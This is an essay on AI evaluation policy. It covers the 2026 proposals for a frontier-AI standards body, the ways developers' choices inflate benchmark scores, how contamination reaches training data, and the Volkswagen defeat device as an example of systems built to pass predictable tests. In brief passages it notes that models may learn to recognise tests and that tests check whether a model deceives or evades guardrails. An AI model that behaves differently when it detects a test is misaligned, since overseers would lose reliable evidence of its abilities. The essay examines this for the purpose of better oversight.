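# Why an AI standards body would need its own private tests, and the problem of independent evaluator access

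## What a testing body does, and where its evidence comes from

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model handles text and tasks well. Because its abilities aren't programmed line by line, and nobody can yet get a complete picture of them from the weights, people find out what a model can do by giving it tasks and looking at the results. Developers, the companies or groups that train models, do this constantly for their own purposes. A testing body is an organisation outside the developers that sets standards for AI models and judges whether models meet them.

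The standard may concern safety, such as whether the model would help an amateur make a pathogen, or performance, such as how often it summarises a medical record correctly. In either case, the body has to obtain test results to judge the model.

Governments already do some of this work. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts eleven jurisdictions with AI safety institutes or similar organisations that test models. The American one, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

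### What a test consists of

Suppose a testing body wants to know how well models find security flaws in software, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. Its staff write 100 short programs and plant one flaw in each. Each test item consists of a program, the question of which line contains the flaw, and the correct answer, such as line 41. The 100 items and the rule for grading them form a benchmark, a fixed test that anyone can use to compare models. A model's score is the share of items it gets right, so a model that finds 50 of the flaws scores 50%. This score is an estimate, because with only 100 items it would typically vary by about five points depending on which programs the staff happened to write.

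Now the staff put the benchmark on the web so that other people can use it. Training data is the text, code and other material from which a model learns, and much of it comes from the web. Suppose 40 of the 100 programs end up in a model's training data with their answers, and the model memorises them. It gets those 40 right without any skill. It gets 30 of the other 60 right, the same rate as before, so its score is now 70% although its ability has not changed. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a model's training data.

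Memorisation is worse than a uniform bonus because it raises weak models' scores more than strong models' scores. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the items and would solve a share *p* of fresh ones, it scores *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. With *c* at 40%, a model that can solve 10% of fresh items scores 46%, and one that can solve 90% scores 94%, so the gap between them shrinks from 80 points to 48. Real memorisation is less even than this, and models differ in how much of a test they have seen, so a weaker model can outscore a stronger one.

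A developer can also raise the score without any leaked test items. It might train the model on thousands of practice programs made the same way as those in the test, until the model learns the habits of the people who plant the flaws, such as, perhaps, often putting them in the function that checks passwords. The score rises, but the model gets no better at finding flaws in software that people actually use. This is called overfitting to a test, which is improvement on a particular test that does not carry over to the ability the test is meant to measure.

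The usual answer to both contamination and overfitting is a private test set, also called held-out, blind or sequestered data. It consists of items and answers that developers cannot see. The staff write 100 new programs, keep them off the web and give them to the model that scored 70%. If it now scores 50%, they have a rough measure of how much the published benchmark overstated its ability. Secrecy works better against contamination than against overfitting. If the same people plant the new flaws in the places they usually choose, a model that has learned their habits will still look better than it is.

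Scores can also be too low. The model in the example finds 50 flaws when it is simply asked to look for them. It might find 75 if testers let it run each program, try strange inputs and make several attempts. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and extra training that a tester uses to bring out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation is the more dangerous error for a safety standard, because the body will pass a model as harmless when a patient attacker can later get it to find all 75.

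Testers already face these problems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, prepared by more than a hundred experts, concluded that current evaluation techniques often fail to anticipate how models perform in real use. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* gives inflated test results and unrealistic test settings as two ways this happens.

### Four sources of evidence

The easiest evidence to get is whatever the developer reports. Developers commonly publish a document with each new model, called a model card or system card, that lists its test scores. A body that relies on these documents has to trust that the developer picked fair tests, ran them competently and disclosed the results that mattered.

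The body can instead run a published benchmark itself. It then no longer depends on the developer's account of the results, but it has to trust that the test items stayed out of the training data and that nobody tuned the model to them.

A testing body can also use evidence from outside evaluators, people or organisations that test a model but do not work for its developer. The developer often chooses them, because nobody can test an unreleased model uninvited. In September 2026, Elon Musk proposed a variant in which the leading developers, including Chinese ones, would test each other's models before release. Whoever the evaluators are, the body has to trust that they did not soften their findings or limit what they examined in order to be invited back.

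Last, the body can write private tests and run them itself. It then has to trust that its test items measure the right thing and have stayed secret, and that the model it received is the one the developer will release. Because outsiders cannot see the items, they have to rely on the body's word for much of what it reports.

A testing body should often combine these sources. In the flaw-finding example, the most informative result was the 20-point gap between scores on the published and private tests, which could be found only by comparing the two.

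### The July 2026 proposal

In early summer 2026, the US government twice held back new models without a settled procedure for doing so. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

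In July, Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a standards body for the most capable models. It would be a public-private partnership or self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, industry-funded organisation that polices American brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them, and it answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join.

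The AI version would start with voluntary review. Developers of "frontier" models would share each one with the body for at most 30 days before release; the essay sets no minimum. Once the assessment had proved "effective and robust", formal rules could quickly follow, and a frontier model would then have to pass before anyone could deploy it in the US market. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological threats and other high-risk fields, and would check for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get around its safety guardrails. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with national security matters. Most of the money would come from industry, which is an obvious target for criticism. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, and according to Axios, independents would hold the majority.

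Hassabis proposed that the body update its tests regularly, "perhaps quarterly to start", and retire those that had gone out of date or that models had come to ace. It would at first develop the tests in consultation with the developers, but should eventually have the technical capacity to create its own held-out tests independently of them, "to prevent overfitting".

Under the plan in Hassabis's essay, testing could become compulsory "quickly" after a successful trial, whereas the private tests would come "eventually", with no date set. The body could therefore make its verdicts binding while it still relied on tests that the developers had helped to write. Benchmarks would also determine which models the body reviewed, since only models that reached certain scores would count as frontier-class and the rest would be exempt. Hassabis expected developers to want the label for its prestige,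 and some surely would, but a developer that wanted to avoid review would have a reason to score low.

His rivals welcomed the proposal. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* reported public praise from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Musk, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the framework "excellent". They agreed more on outside testing before release than on who should have final authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block releases from its first day. Altman favoured a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

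### From proposal to plan

Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of the year. CNN reported on 14 September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had discussed creating an industry standards body, and that Hassabis's July essay had prompted the talks (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. The new body would test advanced models before deployment, according to a summary of CNN's story in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

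OpenAI confirmed the joint work a day later, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. The article also reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, complained that the big American developers were forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

By late September the plan had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three developers meant to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Federal oversight had been one of the plan's main features, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, as Stan (2026) explained in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The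 authority would set standards for testing before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had yet specified its enforcement powers.

The planners also had not decided whether the authority should run safety and capability tests itself, two months after Hassabis put private tests at the end of his plan. A working group was still debating the question, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. Some members doubted that CAISI, which already does some of this testing, had the resources to keep up. They wanted to add tests to CAISI's, but the group had not worked out who would do what.

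Other commitments made in the meantime had little force. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. It provides for independent audits and stronger internal controls, but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in November a study commissioned by California's governor recommended state powers including emergency shutdown orders, and that a revised FRONTIER Act appeared in Congress. The earlier version would have required developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process.

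On 2 December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown had brought no new laws and no real enforcement. The three developers do not appear to have announced a launch of the Standards Authority by then.

### What a testing capability is made of

When Hassabis writes of "technical capacity", or when planners doubt CAISI's resources, they may be thinking of test items, skilled staff, computing power or access to the model. These come from different sources, and a body can have one without the others.

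Test items are the most portable of the four, but a university group can write 100 excellent programs with planted flaws and still have no way to test a model on them before its release.

Staff write the items, do the elicitation, and then work out what happened. Suppose a more realistic version of the flaw-finding test uses 100 large pieces of software, with ten attempts at each. That produces 1,000 records of a model at work. If a specialist needs 20 minutes per record to check whether a success was genuine or a failure was only due to a broken tool, reading them all takes about 333 hours, or eight working weeks for one person. A 30-day review allows about four working weeks. Automated grading can do some of this work, but somebody then has to check the grader.

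Computing power is another limit. If each of those attempts runs for two hours, the test needs 2,000 hours of the model's time, nearly three times the length of the review. The body must therefore run many copies at once, and somebody has to pay for them. Hassabis said funding "would need to be substantial" for two reasons, computing power and world-class talent.

Even a well-funded evaluator gets access to a model only if the developer agrees or a law compels it. The minimum is black-box access, in which the evaluator can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Deep access is anything beyond that, such as a version without safeguards, the model's full reasoning, its weights, information about its training, or time with the developer's staff. CAISI has access of some kind to the models of five developers under agreements that are voluntary on both sides, but people planning the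 new authority doubt that it has enough of the other things a testing body needs. By contrast, the body in Hassabis's essay would have models to test, and money for staff and computers, some time before it had test items that the developers had not helped to write.

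## What goes wrong when developers supply the results

Until a testing body has its own test items, it will have to work largely from developers' results, in which developers have a stake. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, point out that the companies that build and sell AI also help design and promote its evaluations. The same scores then serve as advertising, a governance tool, and evidence for or against regulation.

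Lying about a score is risky, because anyone who can use the released model can rerun a published test. But a developer can raise a score without lying, through the choices it makes between running a test and publishing the result. Most of these choices are defensible individually, and each can change the score.

### Choices that move a score

The developer first decides which tests to run and which results to show. Suppose two models are equally good, and their developers compare them on 20 benchmarks. Chance alone will put each model ahead on about 10. Either developer can then publish accurate results from only the benchmarks its own model won.

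Developers can also choose which version of the model to test. By the end of training they usually have several that do well on different things, and the one with the best score may not be the one customers get. For example, the tested version might reason for an hour over each question, while the product reasons for a minute.

Settings and tools matter at least as much. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks, each of which asks a model to fix a real fault in open-source software. Reiter (2025) describes how Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 model on it and got a score far below the one OpenAI had reported. OpenAI had used a different set-up, which Reiter thought it could perhaps justify, but which made comparison with other models meaningless. He called this gaming the benchmark. Whatever OpenAI intended, a score on such a test measures the model together with the software around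 it, so a developer can change the score by changing the software.

The number of attempts can have a larger effect than any of these. If a model has probability *p* of solving a task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, it solves the task at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 50% and four attempts, that is 94%. A developer that counts a task as solved when any of the four attempts succeeds can truthfully report 94% for a model that fails half of its individual attempts. In practice the gain is smaller, since models tend to fail the same tasks again. Averaging over several attempts, by contrast, makes the score steadier without raising it.

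In a test for dangerous abilities, a developer that wants its model to look harmless can do the opposite and report a single attempt without tools. If the model has a 5% chance of breaking into a computer system on each independent attempt, the reported success rate will be about 5%, but an attacker who can try 50 times has a 92% chance of getting in.

### Gaps and moving baselines in system cards

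The system cards and launch documents of 2025 and 2026 contain many numbers that look comparable but aren't. On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 tasks and later models on all of them, while OpenAI, from its o3-mini model onward, used 477. Leaving out 23 tasks could raise a model's score from 70% to 73.4%, if it solved 350 of the 500 and the omitted tasks were all ones it would have failed. That is the worst case, and developers can have good reasons to drop a task, such as software that won't run on their machines.

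Anthropic also averaged the score of Claude Opus 4.5 over 5 trials and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, over 25, while Google averaged Gemini 3's over 10. Anthropic switched on extended reasoning for Opus 4.6, so some of the difference between the two Claude scores may come from that setting.

Sometimes a score is missing. Anthropic's April 2026 comparison table for Claude Mythos Preview, which a commenter copied into be7a's Hacker News thread *System Card* (2026), gives SWE-bench Verified scores of 93.9% for the new model and 80.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only a dash for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The omission is probably innocent, since OpenAI had concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability, but readers still cannot compare that month's leading models on the same test.

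Safety results have similar problems. In its system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI merged its "harassment" test into its "hate" test and renamed "violence" as "gore", so readers can't directly compare those categories with the ones in earlier cards. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI compared the new model with the latest versions of older models, and warned that their scores might differ from those it published at launch. Both decisions are reasonable, but when a new model beats an old one, outsiders can no longer be sure that the old model is the same version that was scored at launch.

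Developers do publish unfavorable results. The GPT-5.5 Instant card shows the score on gory content falling from the previous model's 0.867 to 0.703, a change OpenAI marked as statistically significant. But developers have no common list of what they must publish. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who reads these cards closely, remarked in *GPT-5.6* that much of what Anthropic puts in its cards is missing from OpenAI's.

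### Picking the best of 27

The best-documented case of selective reporting comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into a rating called the Arena Score using the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each model's strength from which models it beat and which it lost to. The method can therefore rank two models that have never been compared directly. A model that leads another by 50 points can be expected to win about 57% of the votes between them.

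In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) assembled records of about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also sampled contests from the site in early 2025 to look for models that developers were testing under false names. They found 27 from Meta, all in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta. They found none from academic groups. Developers did not have to publish the scores of the variants they tried, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

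A test with right and wrong answers makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Take a test of 500 items and a model whose true accuracy is 70%, meaning the share it would get right if the test went on forever. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one, is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) ≈ 0.0205,

or about 2 points. Now suppose the developer has 27 variants, all with a true accuracy of 70%. Each will score a little above or below that by luck. Among 27 independent draws from a bell curve, the highest lies on average about 2 standard errors above the middle. The best variant should therefore score about 74%, which is 4 points too high. The developer publishes the 74%, and it is an accurate record of a test that really took place.

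The 4-point gain assumes that the variants' errors are independent, but variants of one model that take the same test share much of their error. If the 500 items happen to be easy, all 27 variants score higher. Shared error doesn't affect which variant scores highest, so the gain from choosing among them is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the variants' errors. At a correlation of 0.75, the gain halves to about 2 points, which is still enough to change a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard.

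In a simulation of Chatbot Arena by Singh and colleagues, trying 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of this effect came from a spread between variants that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as more votes came in.

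The two estimates conflict less than they seem to, because they count different sources of variation. The best of 20 draws lies about 1.9 standard deviations above the average, so a gain of 50 points implies that the simulated variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 27 points. LMArena's 11 points imply a standard deviation of about 5. LMArena counted only luck in the voting, whereas Singh and colleagues assumed that variants also differ in how much voters really like them, a difference that doesn't shrink with more votes.

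The researchers also ran a small real test, entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. LMArena replied that the margins of error for the identical pair overlapped, so the gap was statistical noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a developer that can enter many variants and keep the best result benefits from noise.

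LMArena's better argument was that users keep voting after a model's release, so a rating inflated by luck beforehand drifts back to the correct level. LMArena promised that when a developer had tried more than 10 variants in parallel, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It also said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any developer test as many variants as it liked, capacity permitting. It noted that it had helped Cohere, the developer where many of the researchers worked, test nine unreleased models. Singh and colleagues had disclosed the connection themselves.

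New votes remove luck, but a developer with 27 variants can still pick the one that best suits the tastes of Chatbot Arena's voters. That variant will keep winning there whether or not it is more useful elsewhere. LMArena regards this selection as a benefit, since it helps developers find their best models. The programmer Simon Willison disagreed. He thought it encouraged developers to optimize for the leaderboard, and that hiding the other variants' scores deprived everyone else of useful information about how well those developers were doing.

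Developers who enter more variants also collect more of the voters' questions. When Singh and colleagues went from one variant to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They also trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training fixed. As that share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions in the same style, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It improved little on other tasks. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge in place of human voters, so the result may not carry over to the Arena itself, but it still clearly shows that practice on one kind of test can more than double a model's score on it.

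Singh and colleagues recommended that the Arena publish the score of every variant, with no retractions, and limit each developer to perhaps three variants at a time. A testing body could adopt both rules for any test it runs itself.

### Volkswagen and the predictable test

A manufacturer that knows the official procedure in advance can go further than picking a lucky variant and build the product to pass the test. Volkswagen did this with about 590,000 diesel vehicles sold in the United States, from the 2009 to 2016 model years. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, software in the cars turned the full emission controls on only during a test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, gases that damage health.

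The official test took place on rollers in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed pattern of speeds for 31 minutes over 11 miles. Regulators had published the pattern so that any independent laboratory could repeat the test. Contag, Li and colleagues took the engine software apart in *How They Did It* to find out how it recognised a test. When the car started, the software checked whether the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil were within ranges that included test conditions. If they were, it assumed a test was under way and kept the emissions controls on.

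The software then compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. For each official driving pattern it covered, up to seven in later versions, it stored upper and lower limits on how far the car should have gone at each moment. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every pattern, it could not be following a known test, so the software switched to its road settings. Mistaking ordinary driving for a test did Volkswagen little harm, because the car just ran clean for a while.

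The research group whose study exposed this, the International Council on Clean Transportation, had wanted to show European lawmakers that low-emission diesels were feasible, according to Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers involved. It commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel vehicles sold in America. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable instruments in the cars and drove them on five California routes that covered cities, highways and a mountain. One car exceeded the nitrogen oxide limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20. On the official test cycle in a California state laboratory, however, the same two cars emitted roughly half the limit or less. The third car mostly met the limit on the road, so the limit was achievable.

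The report did not name the makers, but WVU Today (2015), the university's news service, later confirmed that the two dirty cars were Volkswagens. Almost 16 months after the report, Volkswagen's engineers admitted to California regulators what they had done. The company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty.

The regulator had tests, and its instruments measured correctly, but Krisher and Daly (2015) reported for the Associated Press that critics faulted the tests for being predictable and outdated. General Motors had taken advantage of a known procedure before Volkswagen did. Contag and colleagues recall that in the early 1990s the company sold Cadillacs whose engines ran dirtier whenever the air conditioning was on, when official tests were done with it off.

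A week after accusing Volkswagen, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wrote to every carmaker. The letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), warned them to expect extra tests on top of the standard ones, under any driving conditions that might reasonably occur in normal use. The agency would not tell the companies what those tests were, according to *EPA Expands Emissions Testing Procedures Amid VW Scandal* (Cook, 2015). The EPA kept the public test, which lets everyone compare cars on the same terms, and added unpredictable tests to check its results.

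The European Union introduced a road test, surprise testing and checks on cars already in use. It also required manufacturers to declare how their emission controls behave, and opened testing to independent third parties. The results were good, judging by the evidence in the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). By November 2018, 463 types of diesel car had passed the road test with a limit of 168 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. Earlier cars built to the Euro 6 standard had averaged around 450 on the road. But manufacturers can still design cars for a more realistic test if they know it in advance, and the report warned that they might now optimise for the road test, which leaves out aggressive driving and temperatures below −7 °C.

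Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to cheat emissions tests, which was a crime. An AI developer might get similarly misleading results without meaning to, because models can learn on their own to recognise tests.

### What developers do better

A standards body should still use developers' results, because they are some of the best evidence there is. Developers know how they trained a model and which tools and prompts suit it, so they can often bring out more of its ability than an outside evaluator with a few weeks of access. If the developer and the evaluator get different results on a dangerous skill, the body should go by the higher one.

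Developers can also test during training. Only someone inside the company can notice a worrying ability as it appears in a half-trained model, then tighten security or change the rest of the training. By the time the body in Hassabis's plan received the finished model, the developer might have been using it internally for months.

Developers also have better material for building tests. OpenAI built some of its safety tests from conversations representative of the difficult cases its models meet in use, partly because models did so well on its older tests that those tests could measure little further progress. An outside evaluator without access to such conversations would have to guess what they look like.

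Testing many variants is ordinary engineering, because a developer has to choose one model to release. The error comes from using the same scores both to choose a variant and to report how good it is. A developer can avoid this by choosing the variant on one test and reporting its score on another.

### What a rerun can settle

A testing body can accept some of the results that developers report after checking them. Scores on published benchmarks are the easiest to check, provided that the developer discloses the exact version of the model, the prompts, the tools, the items it left out and the number of attempts, because the body can then repeat all or part of the test. If it reruns a random 100 of 500 items on which the developer reports 70%, its estimate of the full score will typically be off by about 4 points. That is precise enough to expose a 15-point exaggeration, but not the 4 points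 that a developer might gain by reporting the best of 27 attempts.

Even a full rerun of the test would usually miss the effect of picking the best-scoring variant. A model tends to get the same items right the second time, so the lucky variant that scored 74% will score close to 74% again. On 500 new items of the same kind, its score should drop back to about 70%. New votes correct Chatbot Arena ratings for the same reason. So the body needs items that played no part in choosing the model if it wants to find out whether a good score was partly luck.

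The standards body also has no way of knowing from the outside how many variants the developer discarded, which tests it ran and left out, or what half-trained versions of the model could do. Nor can it tell how hard the developer looked for a dangerous ability, since a halfhearted search and a thorough one can both lead the developer to report "we found no evidence". The body could ask developers to register their tests and variants before they see any results, which would make omissions easier to spot. But a developer could still run a test privately and register it only if the result was good.

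The body can still give some unverifiable claims more weight than others. If a developer reports that its model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the body should generally act on the report while it investigates, because the developer has little to gain from exaggerating except some prestige. A developer does benefit from reporting that its model is harmless, so the body should run its own tests before clearing a model.

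## How test questions get into training, and how much they raise scores

A testing body that runs a published benchmark usually can't see the model's training data, so it has to trust that the test items weren't in it. Test items can reach a model by several routes, and a private test set blocks some of them far better than others.

### From the test to the model

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, much of it gathered from the web. One program follows links and saves pages, and others discard duplicates and, if the developer is careful, delete passages that match well-known benchmarks. The matching is crude, and a question with a few changed words can go undetected because the check OpenAI described for GPT-4, for example, looks for a shared run of 50 characters. Deleting the original page isn't enough either,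 because people quickly copy new benchmarks into code repositories, discussion forums and other datasets (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*).

Some test material was on the web before anyone made it into a test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that many developers train on the open-source projects that the benchmark's tasks come from. A model can learn a repair from the project's own code without training on the benchmark itself. This kind of contamination is mostly accidental, and a private test set prevents it if its writers invent the items instead of collecting them from public sources.

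Filters that compare strings of characters miss paraphrases and translations. Developers produce many paraphrases themselves, usually with no test in mind, by having a model rewrite existing text as extra training material. Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can also pass on test questions if the first model memorised them. Secrecy helps here too, because nobody can paraphrase a question they have never seen, but it doesn't prevent training text from resembling a test question by coincidence.

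Training data often contains matches for test questions by coincidence. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, which its developer publishes, for passages that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the pretraining text. Every item in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, had at least one such match, as did 76% of the items in a set of competition problems from the website CodeForces. One MBPP item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, an exercise any programming teacher might set without having heard of MBPP. The best standard filter caught 6.5% of the matches. The researchers also found about half of another benchmark, ZebraLogic, in the data word for word, an error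 the Olmo team has since fixed.

Developers who write practice material to resemble a test do so deliberately, and this leads to the overfitting described earlier. Their motives may still be innocent, since a good benchmark is also a fair description of what customers want. A private test set prevents this overfitting from raising scores only if its items differ in kind from the ones developers imitated.

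Running a private test can itself put the questions into training data. The evaluator sends each question to the developer's servers, which must process it to produce an answer. The servers may log the question, and a person or an automated process may later select it as training material. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but the developer can have an expert or a stronger model write another. All this could happen by accident if nobody separates the evaluator's traffic from everyone else's. Without technical protection for questions in transit, evaluators rely on developers' promises. *M-GATE* (2026), which presents a translation and grammar benchmark, lists developers' guarantees not to train on test data among the proposed remedies. Evaluators can't easily check whether a developer kept such a promise.

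The last route bypasses training. An agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a web browser) can search for the wording of a hard question and find a page that gives the answer. Han and colleagues (2025) called this search-time data contamination. It leaves no trace in the weights, so probing the model's memory won't detect it, but the agent's search history records it. A private test set prevents this as long as its answers stay offline. With a public test, the evaluator has to block the relevant pages or read the search histories.

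### A simple model of inflation

Let *a* be a model's accuracy on items it has not seen, *m* its accuracy on items it has seen, and *c* the share of items seen. Then

measured score = (1 − *c*)*a* + *cm*.

If *a* is 60%, *c* is 20% and *m* is 95%, the score is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 48% + 19% = 67%. The inflation is the score minus *a*, which equals *c*(*m* − *a*), or 7 points here. The earlier example of memorised programs is the case where *m* is 100%.

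An outsider sees only the 67%, not the three quantities behind it. A model that had seen none of the items and had a true accuracy of 67% would get the same score as one that had seen half of them and remembered them poorly, with *a* at 60% and *m* at 74%. Even an outsider who knew *c* could infer little about the model's true accuracy, because a model can train on an item and retain nothing useful from it.

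Each memorised item helps a weaker model more, as the earlier example showed, but larger models memorise more readily, which raises *m*. *MMBench-Live* (2026) cites a controlled experiment by Kocyigit and colleagues (2025) in which contamination disproportionately favoured larger models. A testing body therefore can't correct a leaderboard by subtracting the same number of points from every model.

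In safety testing, training on the test questions can make a model look either more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. A model that has memorised a virology exam looks more dangerous, which may cause an unnecessary delay. If a model has seen the harmful requests in a refusal test and learned to refuse those particular requests, it looks safer.

The formula also assumes that training on some test questions doesn't change a model's accuracy on the others. Experiments that deliberately add test questions to training data show how accurate this assumption is.

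### Planting test questions on purpose

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small models from scratch on web text. To this text they added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test questions and solutions from MATH, a benchmark of 5,000 competition problems. With up to 10 copies, the models scored close to the uncontaminated baseline. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers in them, scores fell back to nearly zero, so the models had memorized the solutions without learning the mathematics.

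The threshold of 100 copies probably doesn't apply to commercial models. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) and read about 7 billion tokens, or word fragments. A hundred copies of the test made up about 2% of those tokens, but they would make up only about 0.0005% of a training run of 30 trillion. Schaeffer and colleagues found that adding fresh text dilutes the effect of the copies, which suggests that a larger training set needs more of them, but larger models also learn more from each copy. The experiment was too small to show how these two effects combine at commercial scale.

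In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) used larger models and planted the answers in a later stage of training. He wrote 2,048 programming tasks, each with four possible answers, and made the correct one depend on an arbitrary private code, so that a model that hadn't seen the answers could only guess. He then trained two versions of each model, gave each version the answers to a different half of the tasks, and compared the two on the same tasks. Seeing the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a base of about 25%.

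In the formula, *c* was 100% but *m* was only 28% to 36%, even though each answer appeared 64 times in training. If a model had seen a fifth of a test and remembered it this poorly, its score would rise by only 0.6 to 2.1 points. However, the size of the effect partly reflects Singh's choice to run the added training at less than half strength.

Rewording the questions left Singh's score gains almost intact but eliminated those of Schaeffer and colleagues. This is probably because Schaeffer's small models were reciting long solutions, which a slight change can disrupt, while Singh's models had to recall one fact attached to a code that stayed the same in every version of the question. An evaluator who rewords a public test may therefore remove the inflation or leave nearly all of it.

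The most important result for private tests comes from Spiesberger and colleagues, who used MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles. They trained Olmo 3 on copies or close variants of half the items, with worked solutions by a stronger model. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, and it rose as much on the half the model had never seen. An evaluator who had kept that half private would have found no gap between the halves, and could have accepted a score inflated by 20 points as valid.

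After testing that heavy exposure, the researchers mixed variants into ordinary training data at the rate they had estimated for real data, 4 per 10,000 examples for each test item. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on unseen MuSR items than versions trained without the variants. Olmo 3's gain appeared late in training, and was partly due to a drop in the score of the version trained without variants.

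Results differed on other benchmarks. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and one way of rewording them lowered scores. Training on variants of MBPP exercises also raised the model's score on a separate coding benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like learning to program than overfitting. Still, the MuSR result is a good reason for a testing body not to rely only on a private half of a public test. It should also give the model a different test of the same skill and check whether the gain appears there.

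### Gaps between public and private items

In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a private imitation of the popular school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, to compare models' scores on the two tests. Al-Lawati and colleagues cite accuracy drops of up to 13% on GSM1k for model families such as Mistral, though those models are long out of date.

Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) made a more recent comparison with *MCP-Atlas*, a benchmark of 1,000 tasks in which a model must find and combine software tools, such as web search, maps and databases, to answer a request. They split the tasks at random into 500 public and 500 private ones and tested 20 models on both. The public score minus the private score ranged from −0.8 to +9.6 points. This gap averaged +8.4 points for OpenAI's models, +5.2 for Google's, +4.8 for Anthropic's and +3.8 for the open-source models. Only Kimi K2.5 did better on the private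 half.

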